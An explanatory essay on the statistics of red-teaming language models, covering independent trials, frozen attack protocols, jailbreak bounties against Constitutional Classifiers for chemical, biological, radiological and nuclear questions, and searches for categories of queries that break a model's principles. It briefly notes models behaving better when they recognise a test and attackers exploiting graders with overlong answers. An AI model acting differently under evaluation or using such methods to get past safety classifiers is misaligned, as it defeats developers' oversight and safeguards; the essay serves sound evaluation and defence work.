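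To measure its chance of breaking a vulnerable model, a red team has to run its campaign against a model already known to be vulnerable. Kaur says developers often have such models but almost never report how often their red teams break them. The figure can still mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed one trial rather than a hundred. An independent repeat has to start from scratch, with another operator or random seed and no shared notes. If ten such campaigns all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% would take 59 campaigns without a success.

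A team can both adapt its attack and follow a frozen protocol by working in two stages. It first adapts its attack program to the defence on practice tasks, with full knowledge of how the defence works. It then freezes the program and its settings and runs the program on new tasks. If the attackers are human, the team can instead fix their recruitment, briefing, working hours and rewards.

The result is the success rate of that procedure on new tasks. It is not a limit on what attackers can do, because another attacker can write a different program.

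### Why one failed attack proves little

Whatever the reason an attack fails a confirmation test, its failure doesn't show that other attacks would fail too.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness, and a particular attack works on 10% of models that have the weakness and on no others. If the attack fails, the chance that the model has the weakness falls only from 50% to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). GPT-5.6, for example, resisted all the replayed human attacks described earlier, but it did not resist every new attack from GPT-Red.

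An attack can also fail confirmation and still have a substantial success rate. In the email test described earlier, an attack that works on 25 of 250 new inboxes fails to show a success rate above 20%, but it works on 10% of them.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Some red teams look for general failures from the start. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of queries in a domain. The paper focuses on these jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell when an answer was wrong.

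"Constitutional Classifiers" describes a test of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Participants were offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as answers from a model without safeguards. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions, but none on all ten. These counts may be too high, because many of the best-scoring answers exploited the grading system, for example by being so long that they mentioned many of the expected details.

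A public demonstration soon afterwards had a different result. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of that research, describes how 339 people who had passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak a system on eight questions. The classifiers stayed the same throughout. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks to be universal. Another was borderline, partly because its creator had to change it substantially for some questions. If the test had ended after five days, Anthropic would have reported that nobody passed all eight questions.

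Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a lower threshold in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to compare four versions of the defence. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack succeeded on more than five of eight target questions, again using half the detail as the standard for success.

| Defence | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
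| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| A cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version for public use | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The final version had the lowest rate, but the counts are too small to establish the ranking. If the first and last versions were equally vulnerable per query, and queries were independent, the last would have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. Chance would also often produce a difference as large as the one between the third and last versions. The true uncertainty is larger because one person's queries build on each other. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards, the instructions and four of the eight questions before testing the last two versions.

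In the test of the third version, no participant found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme later found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This supports Nasr and colleagues' view that a failed search may only show that the searchers weren't strong enough.

### Do universal jailbreaks need fresh questions?

Participants in the bounties knew the target questions while they developed their attacks, so a high score is a discovery-time result. If questions are independent, an attack that works on half of all questions in a domain has a 14.5% chance of working on at least six of eight. If participants try 20 such attacks, the chance that at least one reaches six is about 96%. Even success on eight out of eight fresh questions would only show, with 95% confidence, that the attack works on more than about 69% of the domain, which is not the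 vast majority.

The developer needs to test an attack on fresh questions before claiming that it works across the whole domain. The developer can decide that the attack is worth defending against without that test, especially if the target questions are the ones it most wants to protect.

If nobody succeeds, the result is more convincing if the attackers knew the questions, because unseen questions would have been harder for them. But the defence could also be fitted to the questions, particularly if the developer trained it on attacks from an earlier bounty. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing half of the questions, and they gave participants the old ones for practice.

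### Searching for categories of query

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories of ordinary request that lead a model to break its developer's principles, such as a rule against sexism. A category might be "queries in Chinese about family roles". One language model proposes categories, and another writes many realistic queries for each. The target model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks the principle. The category's score is based on the average rating, with a filter to avoid queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

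Two kinds of search, tried on seven models and 12 principles, both found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. One trains the category-proposing model to find higher-scoring categories. The other keeps a pool of the queries with the worst answers, asks a language model what they have in common, and tests variations on that description. In one category, requests in Chinese for a list of future technological developments led a model to predict that AI would rule humanity.

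A search over categories of queries is less vulnerable to luck than a search for single prompts, because each category's score is averaged over many queries and one freak answer can't make it high. But the search still picks the best of many categories, so the winning score tends to be too high (the winner's curse). It can also favour categories that the scoring model misjudges. A confirmation test would keep the wording of the winning category unchanged, generate new queries from it and have people check the answers.

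The developer also needs real queries to learn how often users would see such failures, because generated queries may differ from what people ask. If one query in 100,000 belonged to the category and 5% of those led to a violation, a service with 100 million queries a day would produce about 50 violations a day.

### What confirmation costs

Naming the claim resolves much of the disagreement, but a team with a limited number of runs must still choose between searching for flaws and confirming them. Suppose a team has 1,000 agent runs, and each search of 50 runs has a 10% chance of finding a new serious flaw. If it uses all the runs for searching, its chance of finding at least one flaw is about 88%. If it uses half for a confirmation test, with 250 inboxes for the attack and 250 for a harmless control, that chance falls to about 65%.

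How much work confirmation takes depends on what the team has to re-test. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty campaign, the one high-risk attack on the final version took 30 hours to find, but sending a finished attack text to 250 new cases takes 250 queries. A frozen program that searches anew on every case needs many more. If it uses 500 queries per case, 250 cases take 125,000 queries, nearly two thirds as many as in that entire campaign.

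A team that only has to decide whether to fix a flaw may benefit more from another search for attacks than from measuring how often the known attack works. If it would fix the flaw whether the attack worked on 2% or 60% of new inboxes, it can measure the rate later. But to claim that the fixed model is safer than its predecessor, it needs to measure the rate for both models.
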